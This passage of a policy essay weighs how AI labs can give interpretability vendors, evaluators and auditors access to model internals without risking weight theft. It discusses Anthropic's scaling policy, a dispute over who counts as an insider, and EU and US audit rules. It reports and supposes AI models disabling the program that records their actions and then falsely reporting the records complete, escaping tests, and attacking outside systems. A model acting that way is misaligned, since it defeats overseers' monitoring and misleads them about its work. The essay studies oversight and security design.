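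Reviewers receive the report under the policy but aren't guaranteed access to the model. Without access, they can notice a weak argument or a missing experiment, but they can't turn a feature down to check whether the in-house team has misunderstood what it does. A lab could easily fix this by letting reviewers choose a few of the team's experiments and watch staff repeat them.

#### Investing in a vendor

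A lab can also buy a stake in a vendor, as Anthropic has done with Goodfire. The investment supports specialists whose methods Anthropic may find useful, and it doesn't require Anthropic to show them its models. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, as it considered doing, Goodfire's researchers would have become part of an in-house team, and OpenAI's competitors would have had to stop using Goodfire's tools or rely on a rival for them.

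Anthropic's stake in Goodfire also affects which jobs Goodfire could do for it. Under the policy, an organisation that reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. The policy doesn't specifically mention cases where Anthropic owns part of the reviewer, but its general ban on conflicts of interest would presumably cover them. Goodfire could still help Anthropic find the cause of a fault, but it would be a poor choice to assure the public that the fault was gone.

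### What Anthropic's policy says about vendors

Anthropic has become less specific about how it will handle outsiders. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, had detailed requirements for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections Anthropic uses for its more capable models. If Anthropic ran a model on a partner's machines, it had to document how the model would still meet the ASL-3 standard, even if the partner used different safeguards.

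Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that a pause by one careful company could let less careful ones set the pace of development. It also found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid, so it prefers to say what a developer should be able to show, for example that thieves could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

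The current version of the policy still commits Anthropic to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It lists central control over third-party applications and software updates as an example of a precaution against theft, and this would apply to a vendor's tool. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, also reviews major contracts. But the policy has no rule about when a vendor may read activations or hold a copy of the weights. This flexibility lets Anthropic adapt as attacks change, though it also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company has broken its policy.

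### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

A dispute over version 2.2 concerned the undefined word "insider". In that version, Anthropic said that ASL-3 would protect its weights against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". It excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders with access, or the ability to request access, to "systems that process model weights". It did not say whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

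Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that weights are only as safe as the company whose computers hold them. Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have reasons to want a competitor's model. If a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, its staff could get physical access to the machines. Habryka thought Anthropic probably couldn't withstand this and was therefore breaking its promise about corporate espionage. He considered a theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year at about 6%.

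Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the objection. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the policy didn't cover the attack Habryka described.

Karnofsky counts anyone with authorised access as an insider, whoever employs them, and he pointed out that CISA uses the word similarly. Insiders are hard to defend against for much the same reasons whether they work for a lab or for its partner.

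Habryka thought "insiders" plainly meant Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors. The policy listed "internal employees" among possible attackers and dealt with partners' environments separately. He estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from Anthropic's promise, while readers he asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

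The two men were partly counting different people. A technician who can log in to a machine has access to a system that processes weights, but may not have permission to read the weights. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with permission to access the weights, and didn't know why the policy used the wider wording. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff can't read customers' data. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access have often broken such protections, and the TEE.fail attack on enclaves supports that claim.

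Karnofsky's definition makes sense as security terminology, but Habryka's is the more natural reading of Anthropic's policy as written. The difference also matters for tooling vendors. If Anthropic let an outside interpretability researcher work with its weights, the researcher would become a sophisticated insider under Karnofsky's definition, and Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment would no longer cover theft by that person. Under Habryka's, the researcher would still be an outsider, and Anthropic would have to protect the weights from the researcher's employer as it would from any other company.

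In the policy's change log, Anthropic defended the exclusion by arguing that only a "relatively small number of employees" could steal a model, so they didn't much affect the risk. That argument weakens with each vendor and cloud company whose staff get access.

Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification, but version 3.4 still doesn't define the word. It recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers be able to show that even insiders with the highest access couldn't use the AI to cause a catastrophe. That passage mentions "employees and contractors", which probably includes a vendor's embedded researchers but leaves the status of cloud staff unclear. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone.

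### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for dangerous abilities, and a Code of Practice explains how they can meet this duty. According to Hurel and colleagues, companies that sign the Code commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this access includes internal components and versions of the model without safeguards. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

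The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term precisely. Appropriate access may follow best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to their three access levels and suggest when each might be suitable.

| Phrase in the Code | Suggested access | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | AL1 (black-box) | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
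| State of the art | AL2 (grey-box) | A model with much greater abilities than the last |
| More innovative processes | AL3 (white-box) | A sudden leap in abilities, or a release that depends on the test results |

This is their interpretation, and the European Commission hasn't adopted it. A lab could use their table to argue that black-box access already counts as best practice, and an evaluator could use it to argue for white-box access whenever a lab says it will decide on a release after seeing the results. Charnock and colleagues also mention AEF-1, a standard for evaluators, under which evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the property being tested. That rule is more useful for negotiations. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous questions may need only the model's answers, but a test for hidden knowledge may need its activations.

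None of these phrases specifies how secure the evaluator has to be. A lab could therefore offer white-box access in principle and then set security requirements that only a large company could afford.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), it can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue the law exempts such tests as research.

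These inquiries could encourage labs to invite outside evaluators if the labs expect fines for poor testing. But if the Commission also holds labs responsible for what their models do in an evaluator's badly configured environment, they have a reason to keep tests on their own premises.

### Auditors and their deadlines

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company as well as its models. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident the public can be in an audit's conclusions, whereas Charnock and colleagues' levels describe what an evaluator can see. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and look at risks across the organisation. The two highest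 levels still need new technology.

The proposal would let auditors interview staff and see model internals, training processes, records of computing use and internal decisions, as far as each audit requires. To protect secrets, only some of the audit team might see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive even for that, an AI system could write a summary for the auditors. This would be a weak safeguard if the company supplied the AI system, since the auditors would again be relying on the company.

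Brundage and colleagues also want rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between a lab and an auditor. Auditors would check for the risk of model theft, among others, so they might inspect how a lab controls its vendors. Many of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations could gain business from more auditing. That is a reason to scrutinise how much auditing they recommend, but it doesn't weaken their point about labs judging themselves.

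In the United States, the main pressure comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

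The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Hiring an auditor also doesn't determine how much the auditor may see. A company could let one firm examine activations on its premises and give another only a set of documents, and both could count as outside auditors. A lab that wants a credible audit could publish how much access it allowed and which security checks the auditor had to pass.

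### A vendor asks for the weights

In a hypothetical case, a lab plans in four weeks to release a coding model with a trillion weights. In about 3 of every 1,000 simulated jobs, the model switches off the program that records its actions, then reports that the records are complete. The lab's own researchers can't find the cause. An interpretability vendor offers to help and asks for a copy of the weights.

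The lab should first ask what the vendor plans to do with the weights. The vendor probably wants to use activation patching to compare jobs in which the model misbehaved with similar jobs in which it didn't. Collecting 300 examples of the misbehaviour takes about 100,000 jobs. The lab can do all of this on its own machines, so the vendor needs access to the model's internals but not a copy of the model.

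| Choice | What the vendor can do | How soon it can start | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing | – | The lab never finds the cause |
| Structured access | Run approved experiments and see small results | Within days, if the lab already has an interface | A stolen login, or a flaw in the interface |
| On-site work | Use its own tools on large recordings that stay in the lab | After the lab has checked the staff and software | A dishonest visitor, or malicious code in the tools |
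| Transfer | Anything | As soon as the copy arrives | Theft from the vendor, with no way to recall the weights |

A lab can reasonably refuse a vendor access if the vendor has poor security or no better methods than the lab's own team, but refusing doesn't make the model safer. A lab that refuses help and still can't explain the behaviour should delay the release, or release the model only for uses in which it can't reach the recording program.

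Structured access is the best place to start if the lab has already built an interface. If the lab has to build one, four weeks may not be enough. On-site work would then be quicker and would also let the vendor train a new feature dictionary.

Transferring the weights to the vendor is simplest for the vendor but worst for the lab, because the weights would be only as safe as the vendor's own systems. The vendor would also have to contain a model that is known to switch off the program that monitors it. Few vendors will have practised this, and Anthropic's incidents show that even specialist testers can leave an internet connection open.

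#### Weighing transfer against on-site work

Suppose that the vendor has a 70% chance of finding the cause in time if it works on-site, and a 75% chance if it has its own copy. Suppose also that the chance of theft is 0.1% on-site and 2% after a transfer. These figures are invented, but they make the comparison clearer. If C is the cost of not finding the cause in time and L is the cost of losing the weights, transfer is better only if

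0.05 × C > 0.019 × L,

which means that losing the weights would have to cost less than about 2.6 times as much as missing the deadline.

Because the lab can postpone the release, C should be what the lab would lose from a delay rather than the harm the faulty model might do. In a delay of a month or two, a lab would lose sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. A thief could use a stolen model for years, so L is almost certainly more than 2.6 times C.

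The comparison changes if competition would make the lab release the model on time whatever the vendor found. C would then include the harm from the fault, which might make transfer look worthwhile. Delaying the release would still be safer, because transfer would increase the risk of theft to make up for the lab's unwillingness to wait.

#### Giving the vendor a different model

If the vendor can't work on-site, the lab may be able to reproduce the fault in a model whose theft would do little harm, and share that model instead. Anthropic did something similar in August 2026, although it kept the work in-house. It suspected that models learn to misbehave when they can cheat during training, so it trained one on 80 sets of tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model attacked systems outside its test environment to complete its tasks. Anthropic's production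 models didn't do this to the same degree.

The lab in this example could fine-tune an open model on the training tasks it suspects and send that model to the vendor. If the open model also starts switching off its records, the vendor can study it freely and suggest a cause, which the lab can then check in its own model. If it doesn't, the lab has lost some time but no secrets. The fine-tuned model may still reveal something about the lab's training tasks, so the lab would have to choose them carefully.

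#### Who else should see the result

The European Code's access commitments cover independent evaluators, so they don't oblige the lab to give a hired vendor access. An independent evaluator examining the same fault would have a stronger claim. Charnock and colleagues' interpretation would support white-box access in this case, because the release depends on the result. The lab could provide that access through an interface or on-site, without handing over a copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues' proposal doesn't require a copy either, since auditors would work on the company's premises.

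The lab could then ask its outside auditor to check the vendor's conclusion. If the vendor says that turning down one feature stops the behaviour, the auditor could choose 10,000 new jobs, watch the lab run them with the feature turned down, and count how often the model still switches off its records. Without the fix, the auditor would expect about 30 cases. The lab should decide before the test how many cases would stop the release, so that the deadline doesn't influence the decision.
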